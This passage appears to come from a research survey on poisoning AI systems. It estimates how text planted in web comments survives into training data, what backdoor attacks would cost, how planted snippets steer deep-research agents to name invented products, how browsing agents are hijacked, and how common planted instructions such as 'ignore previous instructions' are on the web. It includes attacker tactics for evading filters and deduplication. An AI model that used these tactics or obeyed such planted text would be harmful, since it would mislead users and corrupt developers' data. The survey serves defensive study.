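Maintainers of six of the ten datasets responded to the image attack by adding cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one byte of an image changes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to verify these hashes in img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. However, the check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes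 because site owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. The maintainers of LAION-400M therefore made the check optional, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes at all. Carlini and colleagues also warned Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until editors had reviewed it. They do not report that Wikipedia adopted either idea.

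Neither remedy works for a general web crawl. Site owners often change their pages for legitimate reasons, so there is no trusted original to compare a page with. Nobody reviews the web as Wikipedia's editors review articles, either.

### From a comment to a training document

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate the inclusion probability of text planted on ordinary pages. It multiplies three probabilities:

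P(included) = P(page accepts planted text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The second probability covers only pages that passed the first step, and the third only pages that passed the first two. The team applied the method to comments, using pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release. Because Common Crawl had already collected these pages, the sample excludes sites that block crawlers.

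They first scanned 181,857 pages for the code that comment systems leave in a page and found it on 3.4%. Next, they replaced real comments in the archived pages with their own short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, about the length of the hiking comment. When they extracted the text with Resiliparse, the tool used for Dolma 3, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Finally, they passed the pages through Dolma 3's published filters. The table shows how few comments remained after each step.

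| Step | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together pass 5.5% of pages, and the whole chain passes about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, but the published figures for the steps multiply to 0.134%, so 0.13% is the better number. The gap is small compared with the other uncertainties.

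Most of the loss is unrelated to the planted text. The rule-based and English filters together pass about 12% of the pages with comments, and *Olmo 3* reports that comparable filters kept about 15% of all crawled pages. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages survived filtering with their original comments and 5.5% with planted comments, a difference they don't consider significant.

Better wording doesn't help planted comments survive much either. The team had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments for various false messages and revise them over several rounds based on which ones got through, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. One comment claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, yet the page carrying it scored roughly 300 times the minimum that the quality filter required for the page's topic. Since the filter scores whole pages, an attacker has more to gain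 from choosing the right page than from rewording the comment.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents available for Dolma 3. The first figure is a share of the pages crawled, whereas the second is a share of the documents left after most of the filtering. Dolma 3 began with 252.6 billion crawled documents, and 0.13% of those is about 330 million. Removing duplicates cut the collection as a whole by three quarters, which would leave about 80 million, roughly twelve times the number of Wikipedia documents. So the comparison understates how much of the data comments could reach. But it assumes that someone comments on every suitable page in eleven years of crawls, which no attacker could do.

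### Advertisements and rewritten text

An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots from the same Common Crawl release. In 92.9% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

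Some crawlers run scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Most ad slots now filled, but three quarters held a separate embedded page, which a text extractor can't read from the main page. Only 5.6% contained readable text, which was stray code and topic links that Google shows in unsold slots. None of it came from an advertiser. This rules out automatically placed advertisements as a way to plant text, but the team did not study sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and puts on the page as ordinary text.

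Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this step separately, so the 0.13% figure doesn't include its effect. They took pages that had passed every filter, planted text for each of the four attacks from Zhang, Rando and colleagues' training experiments, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

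| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A prompt repeated after a trigger | the exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | the harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better | the claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes strings that look like mistakes and keeps most statements that read like normal prose. If a developer rewrote all its web text this way, an attacker who wanted 250 gibberish documents in the final data would need to get about 21,000 through the earlier filters. The false claim about water filters would lose only about a third of its copies.

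Rewriting therefore works well against the gibberish backdoor, which survived post-training in Zhang's experiments, but poorly against brand preferences, which faded after fine-tuning in Graf's larger models. Nobody has tested rewriting on the prose rules that Hu and colleagues used to plant a command. A rewriting model would probably preserve such a rule's meaning, but the attack works only if the exact web address also survives.

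### What an attack would cost

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n documents in the final data needs about n/p attempts. The training experiments suggest three values for n. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues found a faint trace of their planted command with 2,500 documents, but their strong results came with about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens.

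| Documents wanted | Pages tried | Comments posted | Comments posted to match the amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 | 210,000 |
| 2,500 | 1.9 million | 63,000 | 250,000 |
| 500,000 | 385 million | 13 million | 51 million |

The second column divides by 0.13%, as Graf and colleagues do. They conclude that 250 documents would take between 100,000 and a million pages, even if the true probability is somewhat lower, and that automated commenting can reach that many. But 0.13% is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl, and an attacker would skip the 96.6% of pages that have no comments. On pages with comments, the chance is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so 250 documents would take only about 6,300 comments, as the third column shows.

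The last column adjusts for document length, which brings the estimate back up. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu's about 200, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If a model has to see the same total amount of planted text, 250 of Souly's documents correspond to 8,400 surviving comments. We don't know whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more, so the real figure could be near either column's estimate or near neither.

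Longer comments may not solve this problem, because HALFLIFE's survival rates come from short, fluent questions and answers. The documents Souly and colleagues tested contained long runs of gibberish, which would be more likely to trigger symbol filters and alert a moderator if posted as a comment. Multiplying HALFLIFE's survival rates by the effect Souly and colleagues measured assumes that gibberish would survive as often as fluent text.

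An attacker can also improve the odds by choosing where to post. The English filters remove about 60% of the pages that reach them, so posting only on English pages would raise each comment's chance of surviving from 4% to about 10%. Because Common Crawl's archive and Dolma 3's filters are public, an attacker could check which pages have passed before. If the crawler returned to those pages and they passed again, most of the comments would survive, and planting 250 documents might take only a few hundred comments. Graf and colleagues raise the possibility of using this public information but did not test how much it would help.

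For small targets, Wikipedia is also more attractive than its 0.067% share suggests. At Carlini's success rate of 6.5%, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 well-timed edits, fewer than the 6,300 comments. But Wikipedia's editors would probably notice thousands of bad edits in one day, while comments would be spread over many sites with nobody watching them all.

The number of pages an attacker must try in Hu's attack depends heavily on whether success follows the number of planted documents or their share of the data. The experiments on the attack don't settle this. If the number matters, 500,000 documents would also be enough for a much larger training collection. If the share matters, reaching 0.1% of Dolma 3's final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 30 million planted documents. To get that many into the mix, the attacker would have to try about 23 billion pages, roughly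 a tenth of all the pages Dolma 3 was made from.

### What the estimate leaves out

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming anyone. Instead, they set up a private site using WordPress, which runs 85% of the pages with comments that they found. They confirmed that a comment posted there appeared in the page's code and in the extracted text. But the site had no moderator, and its default settings let anyone comment. Real sites often have spam filters, and popular ones have people who delete promotional posts. If these stopped nine comments in ten, every estimate of how many comments an attacker must post would rise tenfold.

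The 3.4% also counts pages that have comments, whether or not they still accept new ones. In a larger scan of the same crawl, the team found 372,883 pages with a comment system, and visitors could post without creating an account on 84,429 of them (23%). At a 4% survival rate, these open pages alone could yield about 3,300 documents, far more than 250. Reaching 500,000 documents would take about 150 times as many pages.

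HALFLIFE also assumes that the crawler will return to the page after the attacker has posted. Common Crawl doesn't collect every page in every crawl, and a moderator may delete the comment before the crawler returns. Deleting the comment after a crawl has captured it can still keep it out of the training data. When Dolma 3's developers found several nearly identical copies of a page, they kept the one from the latest crawl, so if the newest copy lacks the comment, the older copy containing it may be dropped. This can happen only if the developer includes a later crawl and the copies are similar enough to match.

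Graf's team included a test for duplicates, and it removed nothing. But a sample of pages from one crawl contains few repeats, whereas Dolma 3's developers compared pages across 104 crawls. Dolma 3's developers also removed repeated passages within pages, but only those of 500 bytes or more. A 37.5-word comment is roughly 220 bytes, so an attacker could paste the same one everywhere. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues describe an older, stricter pipeline in *Dolma* (2024). It looked for repeated paragraphs of web text, so a comment pasted word for word as its own paragraph would probably have survived only once. An attacker could avoid that by having a model write thousands of different versions.

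All the filtering figures come from this one open pipeline and apply only to English. Other pipelines may be stricter or more lenient. In this pipeline, Dolma 3's developers repeated the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times in the final mix. A comment on one of those pages could therefore count seven times towards the dose, while HALFLIFE counts it once.

User comments can also enter training data by a route that HALFLIFE doesn't cover. After pretraining, the developers of Olmo 3 trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, 5.9% of which came from Reddit. They picked forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini turn posts and their replies into multiple-choice questions. Graf's rewriting test suggests that a fluent false claim could survive this conversion more often than not, but the test used a different format, and nobody has measured how often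 false claims survive conversion into multiple-choice questions.

Commercial laboratories' practices are the largest unknown. These laboratories run their own crawlers, which may visit other sites, return more often or run a page's scripts, and they don't publish their filters. The inclusion probability would be close to zero at a laboratory that discards comments during text extraction, but could be well above 0.13% at one that values forum discussions. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth for any particular commercial model.

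## Experiments on search-using assistants and browsing agents

Text planted for live retrieval doesn't have to get through a curation pipeline, but a search has to return the page and the model has to use what it finds there. Some experiments measure both steps, while others give the model the planted text and measure only the second, so success rates from different studies often can't be compared directly.

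### From fixed document stores to live search

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They demonstrated data theft and other attacks on deployed systems, as Nguyen, Guo and colleagues recount in *INFUSE* (2026).

PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou, Geng and colleagues, uses false claims instead of instructions. The attacker adds a few documents to the fixed store that a retrieval-augmented system searches, and the system then gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. In one version, each document starts with the question, which helps the retriever match the document to it, and continues with text that supports the wrong answer. The attacker needs write access to the store.

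Small test collections can make such attacks look easier than they would be on the web. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one false document for each of 100 questions from a collection of about 2.7 million passages, but indexed only 115 to 127 of the clean passages, so nearly half of the indexed documents were poisoned. The success rates of 86–91% on those questions show that models accept a well-written false document once they have it, but not how often a web search would return one.

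### One comment on a page that agents keep finding

In their attacks on deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech assumed a much less powerful attacker, who can post a comment or edit a wiki like anyone else and run ordinary searches to see which pages come up. They tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with live Google results and with GPT-4o-mini writing the reports.

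The agents answered 176 questions in 11 topic groups, including antivirus software, roadside assistance and cancelling an internet contract. Each group had one to three basic questions and ten rewordings of each. The team chose topics where people value community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so the questions don't represent web searches in general.

An attacker who wants to reach many people needs a page that agents retrieve however users phrase their question. Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of questions in a group of related questions for which the agent retrieves it. User-generated pages made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved. STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions in the same group, while Co-STORM retrieved 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question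 comparing two vacuum cleaners. Questions about cancelling services produced the most overlap, and those about weight-loss supplements produced almost none.

Some of this overlap is unsurprising because the questions within a group are mostly rewordings of one another. But STORM and Co-STORM also had 37 recurring pages in common, so a single comment on one of those pages could reach users of both agents.

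To test an attack without posting anything, the team put a program between each agent and the search service. The agent ran real searches, and the program added the planted text to the results only when they included a target page. The target was the user-generated page that had come up most often when the same agent answered the same group of questions without interference. A real attacker would have to guess that page from ordinary searches, so these exposure rates may be somewhat too high.

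The planted text promoted invented products and businesses, so the agents could only have got those names from it. In the main test it was about 13 words long. The agents couldn't open Reddit pages and usually saw only a search snippet of about 25 words, so the planted text made up roughly a third of the snippet once it was added.

### From exposure to mention

A run counts as exposed if the search returns the target page and the agent receives the altered text. A mention means that the report contains the invented name. No report contained the name without exposure, so the overall mention rate is a simple product:

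Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

With one page altered to include planted text, Co-STORM's search returned that page in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of those runs produced a report that named the invented product. The product therefore appeared in 30.7% of all reports (0.606 × 0.506).

| One altered snippet | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
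| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the planted content, but in the results that range is the mention rate among exposed runs only. Of all reports, 22–37% named the product.

Altering the three most frequent pages instead of one raised the overall rates to 33–46%. Tripling the number of comments added only 9 to 11 percentage points because the first page already appeared in most runs.

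In a second test, the agents received full Reddit threads from an archive, with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. When exposed to it, Co-STORM mentioned the planted content in 52.5% of cases, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Each agent's rate was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with three altered snippets. Zhang and colleagues describe the decline from the snippet test as modest, but they compare three altered threads with one altered snippet. Overall, including cases without exposure, the agents mentioned the planted content 18–31% of the time.

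The agents' designs explain part of the difference between them. Co-STORM puts every snippet into its store of findings, so it cited the altered page in all exposed runs. Only about half of those reports named the product, however. OmniThink uses only the passages most similar to each section of its report, which often excludes the planted text.

Results also varied by topic. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in every exposed run but never named an invented cryptocurrency. The team suspects that models are more sceptical of unknown coins. Each group had only 11 to 33 questions, so the figures for single topics are rough.

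### The supplement forums

In spring 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, their reason was that sellers were flooding the forum to influence chatbots' answers. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) records the case in a database of AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues link the ban to publicity about their paper, but the moderators blamed the spam, and 404 Media reported the ban a week before it covered the paper.

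One of the moderators later described a typical post. Someone asked for advice about cholesterol and attached screenshots from a dose-tracking app. The poster added a link to the app only after the thread had attracted comments, so such a thread looks harmless when a moderator first checks it. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that the moderator believes the app's makers were behind the post.

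Zhang and colleagues then estimated what an attack of this kind could achieve. They adapted 460 questions from real posts on supplement forums, ran them through Co-STORM, and planted snippets that recommended a compound that doesn't exist. The agent received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (46.5% of the exposed runs and 10% of all runs).

The conditional rate is close to Co-STORM's 50.6% in the main test, so almost all of the drop in the overall rate, from 30.7% to 10%, comes from lower exposure. Because these questions differed more from one another, a few pages covered fewer of them. The 10% rate is probably a better estimate for an attack on a broad subject, while the 30.7% rate applies to an attack on one question that people phrase in different ways.

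The paper's introduction describes the 10% as reports that recommend the compound, but the test counted any report that contained its name. One example report in the paper says only that some users had switched to the compound and had better results. A reader might still try it, but this is weaker than a recommendation from the agent itself.

### Pages handed to the model

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, ran a real web search for each of 225 product questions, saved ten result pages, and replaced the main brand in some of them with an invented one. They then gave 12 models the same ten pages for each question, with no retrieval during the test. Every run exposed the model to the altered content by design, so their rates are comparable with Zhang's conditional rates, not with the overall ones.

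When the top three pages were altered, the invented brand appeared in 13.3–73.8% of the models' answers, and 99% of those answers included it in their numbered list of recommendations. When the pages were unaltered, it appeared in none of 275 answers.

A single altered page had an effect only if it came first, where it fooled the models in 2–27% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 1–4% in positions two to ten. This test covered only electronics and home appliances, the categories where models were fooled least often, so a single page might do more harm in others. With three altered pages, the models were fooled in an average of 22.8% of answers about phones and computers and 81.7% of those about restaurants. The average was 32.8% for camping gear, the category closest to the water filters in the hiking comment.

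Models resisted best in the categories where they tended to recommend the same real brands when given no pages (the correlation was −0.65). A model that learned about the market in training can weigh that information against the page. This may also be why Zhang's invented roadside company did so well, since models probably learned little about local towing firms.

Luo and Chen's main attack removes the real brand from the page, which someone commenting on a forum can't do. Another version only adds a promotional paragraph, as a commenter could, and it was the weakest of the three they tried. The surviving mentions of real brands seem to steer the model back towards those brands.

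In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) also gave models saved pages, but promoted real businesses. They asked two Claude models for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tours, saved the pages the models had found, and edited one of them. In each of up to 20 rounds, an attacking model proposed an edit, the target model answered again from the same pages in the same order, and a judge reported the business's new rank.

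The business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials. It never ranked first in 160 answers from unaltered pages, so the edits caused the change. When the team replayed the 62 successful edits in fresh sessions, the business ranked first 80.5% of the time. Only 12 trials succeeded on the first edit, so seeing the answer and trying again greatly improved the attacker's chances. However, the trials covered only eight combinations of query and model, and success varied widely among them.

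### Agents that search a closed collection

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents run their own searches in a collection the researchers had built from 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones, five for each of 154 invented brands. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, and the agent then chose which pages to open.

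The team wrote the planted pages at three levels of sophistication. At the first level, a page simply asserted that the brand was good. At the second, the claim appeared inside a plausible guide or ranking. At the third, several pages seemed to support one another with ratings, certificates and customer reports. The brand, the claim and the number of pages were the same at all three levels.

The team counted an agent as fooled if its final answer was favorable to the invented brand, and calculated the rate over exposed runs only. With a standard prompt, the ten agents' rates averaged 43% at the first level, 48% at the second and 51% at the third, though not every agent did worse at each step. The published percentages are consistent with 64 or slightly fewer exposed runs out of 120 in each condition, so the rates over all runs would be about half as high.

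Under the standard prompt, the agents opened independent evidence about the brand in only about 2% of exposed runs. In most runs, they therefore had little besides their training to check the planted pages against.

Bi and colleagues also tested whether letting a model do its own searching changes how often it endorses the invented brands. Two models answered the same questions from the same collection under two conditions. In one, they could search and open pages over several rounds. In the other, they received the full text of the top pages from a single search and had to answer at once. Both models endorsed the invented brands less often when they could keep searching, even on questions where they had seen planted text in both conditions. Studies that give models the pages directly may therefore overstate how often the same text would mislead a searching agent.

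This could also help explain why two studies found opposite effects of reasoning. Luo and Chen found that turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the fooled rate by 18 points in one small model and 9 in another. Bi and colleagues found that it lowered the rate by 16.0 and 9.7 points under the standard prompt. Bi and colleagues' agents could look for more evidence when in doubt, while Luo and Chen's models could only reread the same ten pages. But the two teams also tested different models, which may be the cause instead.

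| Study | How the planted text reached the model | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | the agent's live search found the page, and a program altered the result | the report contains an invented name | 38–51% of exposed runs, 22–37% of all runs (one snippet) |
| Bi and colleagues | the agent's own search of a closed collection | the answer speaks well of an invented brand | 27–60% of exposed runs at the first level, 32–69% at the third |
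| Luo and Chen | handed over, with three of ten saved pages altered | the answer contains an invented brand | 13–74% |
| Caville and colleagues | handed over, with one saved page edited repeatedly | a real business reaches first place | 50% of trials within 20 edits |

### What the attacker pays

The attack that Zhang and colleagues studied takes very little effort when it targets a single topic. The hiking commenter would search for water filters in a dozen wordings, note which forum thread kept appearing, and post one comment there. Triedman, a co-author of the study, told 404 Media that attacks on these systems are "usually so much dumber than you think".

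A high search ranking is normally the expensive part of an attack. Luo and Chen's single altered page had almost no effect unless it ranked first, and companies spend more than $80 billion a year on search optimisation, according to Zhang and colleagues. An attacker can avoid that expense by commenting on a thread that already ranks well. In Luo and Chen's mostly Chinese searches, the top result was a user-generated page for 52% of questions.

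The emulation leaves out moderation, which would make the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the comment would survive it. If moderators and spam filters removed nine in ten such comments, the 31% for Co-STORM would fall to about 3% per comment posted. Reddit told 404 Media that it has sophisticated systems for detecting coordinated manipulation. But a short, fluent recommendation looks like what honest users write, and a moderator can't easily forbid people from naming a restaurant they like.

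Second, an agent that reads only snippets will see the comment only if the search engine quotes it. The emulation added the planted words to the snippet every time, but a real search engine might quote another part of the thread. The full-thread test doesn't depend on this, so its overall rates of 18–31% are more reliable for an agent that opens pages.

Finding effective wording can take more work than posting it. Caville and colleagues used 443.6 million tokens over 124 trials, or about 3.6 million per trial, mostly because the target model reread long pages in every round. An attacker could do this privately with saved pages and post only the wording that worked. The team tested whether wording transferred between models in both directions on only one query. Wording developed against the newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, always worked on the older Claude Haiku 4.5, but wording developed against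 Haiku worked on Sonnet only 17.5% of the time.

Getting 250 documents into training data through comments would take about 6,300 postings at the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured. The retrieval attack needs far fewer postings, but each topic needs its own comment, and the effect ends when the comment disappears or the thread drops out of the search results. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long a page keeps its place in the results.

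### Hijacked actions

Researchers use copies of websites to test whether planted instructions can hijack a browsing agent's actions. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, describes the main test environments. WebArena runs realistic versions of a shop, a forum and other sites in isolated containers, and VisualWebArena adds screenshots for agents that read pages as images. The Zoo connects its sites so that an agent can go from an email to a shop and back. It also lets researchers reset everything to the same state before each run.

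A test case combines a harmless task from the user, such as replying to a forum post, with a goal for the attacker, such as making the agent reveal private data. Researchers put an instruction somewhere the agent is likely to read it, run the agent, and check what it did. In WASP, a benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, people chose the instruction's page, position and wording by hand.

Syros and colleagues automated this work. Their system first runs the agent on the harmless task and ranks the parts of each page that the agent pays attention to. It puts a placeholder in the top-ranked spot, runs the agent again, and writes an instruction based on how the agent responds. If the full attack fails, the system uses the record of the run to choose another wording or place. It found 44 working attacks on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another. This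 count comes from a persistent search for weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary visit would go wrong.

The attacker in these tests needs only an ordinary user account to plant the instruction. But to develop the instruction, the attacker must run a copy of the agent and read the messages between the agent and its model.

### What counts as a hijack

Benchmarks differ in how much the agent has to do before the attack counts as a success. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP records partial progress toward the attacker's goal separately from full completion. An agent that clicks on the attacker's link but then returns to its task has made partial progress, though it may have done no harm.

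Nguyen and colleagues used two methods to score attacks on command-line agents, which face much the same problem. A program looked for traces of the attack, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server, while a language model read the whole record of the run. The language model did not count a run as compromised if the agent merely noticed or quoted the planted text. Across 19 models, the average success rate was 19.6% according to the language model, about a quarter higher than the 15.4% according to the program.

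Measured success also depends on the number of attempts allowed. *LoginTrap* (2026), which tests fake login pages, counts a trial as a success only if the attack works from beginning to end. It also reports the share of pages that succeed at least once within a fixed number of attempts. This share is usually higher than the success rate for single trials, and it matters to a criminal who needs only one victim.

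*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Contestants made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time. Many attempts were presumably experiments by people still learning what worked, so the 3% doesn't measure the risk from a practised attacker who reuses a successful text.

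A benchmark can also measure damage to the user instead of the attacker's success. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) records only whether the agent completes its assigned form. An agent could ignore the attacker's instruction but still fail because the planted text distracted it, or it could do what the attacker wanted and then complete the form. To distinguish these cases, a test must record both whether the agent completed the form and whether it followed the attacker's instruction.

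*BrowseSafe++* (2026) warns that converting a page from one representation to another can remove or change an injection. An agent that reads a page's code and one that reads a screenshot of it may therefore not face the same attack.

### Why claims and instructions need separate measures

When a web page contains a planted instruction, the right behaviour is usually clear. An agent shouldn't send a password to a stranger if the user didn't ask it to, and a program can check whether it did. A planted claim often leads to no forbidden action that a program could detect. If the user asked for a recommendation and the agent gave one based on the claim, judging the agent requires knowing whether the claim is true and how much other evidence was available.

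To show that planted text changed an assistant's answer, researchers need either a comparison with unaltered pages or an invented name that could have come only from that text. Invented names make successful attacks easy to count, but experiments that use them leave out the common case of a real company promoting itself. Caville and colleagues handled that case by recording a real business's rank before and after each edit.

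When they added claims to the visible text of a page, such as a ready-made ranking, the business reached first place in 10 of 12 trials. Instructions in the visible text succeeded in only 2 of 12. A combined success rate of 50% would hide this difference. Sonnet sometimes recognised the instructions as an attack and named the page they came from, but it spotted the false claims less consistently.

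This comparison applies only to rankings. Caville and colleagues didn't ask the models to send an email or make a purchase, and a false product review can't easily make an agent do either. A model may resist commands better than its predecessor but still repeat a false claim about water filters just as often.

### What emulation can't show about commercial systems

Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents and examined the sources in the reports. They chose this method because they couldn't alter what the companies' servers retrieve and considered it unethical to publish false claims on the live web.

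Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages in 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%). It cited some of them repeatedly, including one video about cancelling an internet contract 19 times. OpenAI's agent cited such pages in only three of 748 citations. It may not retrieve them, may reject them after reading, or may use them without citing them, and the reports don't show which is true. An attacker would be unlikely to succeed in the first two cases but might still succeed in the third.

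Caville and colleagues looked for a way to replay altered pages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They needed a search tool that shows the page text it extracts and accepts substitute results. OpenAI's does neither, and they found no Google tool that does both. Anthropic's interface does both, so the study covers only Claude. The team warns that replay isn't equivalent to live search, where a ranking or filtering step might drop the edited page before the model reads it.

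Emulation also holds the rest of the web fixed, whereas on the live web a new comment could change a page's position in the search results, and other companies could post comments of their own. The written reports in Zhang's study came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, although Bi and colleagues found that much newer models also endorse invented brands. Neither study shows how often a commercial assistant's own search would retrieve the planted text.

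## Scans of the open web for planted instructions

Several teams have searched large collections of real web pages to find out how many planted instructions are already online. Experiments with altered pages measure only what such instructions can do to a model.

### A search through 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed of these searches. They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a detection model on that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They started with examples such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to make a list of 3,963 phrases.

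Many pages that contain such a phrase are tutorials or news stories about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups with similar wording and page structure, opened representative pages in a browser, and checked the remaining cases one by one. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches from Common Crawl, or 43%. The confirmed matches were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000. The paper calls the practice widespread. That seems too strong for such a low rate, although the true rate must be higher because the phrase list can't catch every planted instruction.

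The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no web page links to. It searched them only for pages containing the phrases, so the results don't measure how common planted instructions are. These results raised the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and supplied 86% of the 2,042 hosts, so any percentage of hosts in the combined data mostly reflects what Censys and Shodan returned.

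A site owner can put the same instruction on every page, and many people copy instructions from one another. If wordings that differ only in details such as a number or a topic are grouped into one template, 54 templates account for 95% of all planted instructions found. The most common template, a demand for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages from only two hosts.

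### Who plants instructions, and why

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances into their own sites. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements. Visitors' comments and posts contained 220 instances (1.8%), on 127 pages. If 3.4% of the crawled pages had comments, as Graf and colleagues found in a later release, visitors left a recognisable instruction on about three in every million pages with comments.

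The reviewers also labelled the intended purpose of each instruction. Some instructions have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instances | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model | 8,894 | produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | do not reuse this page or train on it |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | include a certain phrase in a form or reply |
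| Unclear | 2,632 | drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote something | 1,521 | cite this page, or review it only positively |
| Steal information | 13 | reveal hidden instructions or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and protecting content and exposing bots as defensive, but the distinction is often unclear. In one text from their collection, the writer demands random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property. The writer probably saw both as self-defence. Site operators wrote most of the instructions themselves, so many of the disruptive ones may be attempts to spoil the data for scrapers. Theft is very rare, although another 157 instances, counted under disruption, are attempts to make a model run commands, such as one that deletes a database.

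Many of the planted instructions address the crawlers that collect training data, but a model in pretraining learns to predict instructions without carrying them out. An instruction can be followed at that stage only if the developer uses another model to rewrite or sort the pages, because that model reads the instruction in its context. The scans therefore mainly measure a threat to live retrieval.

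### Text that people don't see

About half of the instances (7,887) are in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Others are in code comments, metadata, or the structured data that sites provide for search engines. Browsers don't display any of these parts, which together contain 70% of all instances.

The other 4,608 instances were in ordinary page elements. When the team loaded those pages in January 2026, it could still find and examine 2,939 of the texts, of which 2,703 were hidden and 236 visible. The usual methods of hiding text were matching its colour to the background, covering it with another element, and placing it outside the visible area. The team counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, so some of the hidden text may be pale text that a person could read with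 effort.

Whether hidden text reaches a model depends on how a program converts the page. An extraction tool that works on the page itself doesn't process the HTTP headers, so a curation pipeline or agent that relies on such a tool won't pass them on. Text hidden only by the page's styling often gets through. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test using a fake council page about bin collections, with six instructions, each placed in a different way. Text extraction dropped the code comment and the image description. The other four instructions, including white text on a white background, came out as ordinary sentences beside the collection days.

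### How the page format changes the result

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether real planted instructions work. They drew 100 different instructions from their collection, each with a page that contained it. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. This made 5,200 trials, and they checked each answer by hand. The plain text format is the page with its markup stripped out. The HTML format keeps the markup, and the raw response adds the headers. The snapshot is a structured description of the page as a browser renders it. The last column of the table leaves out failed runs.

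| Format | Followed the instruction | Run failed | Followed, among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
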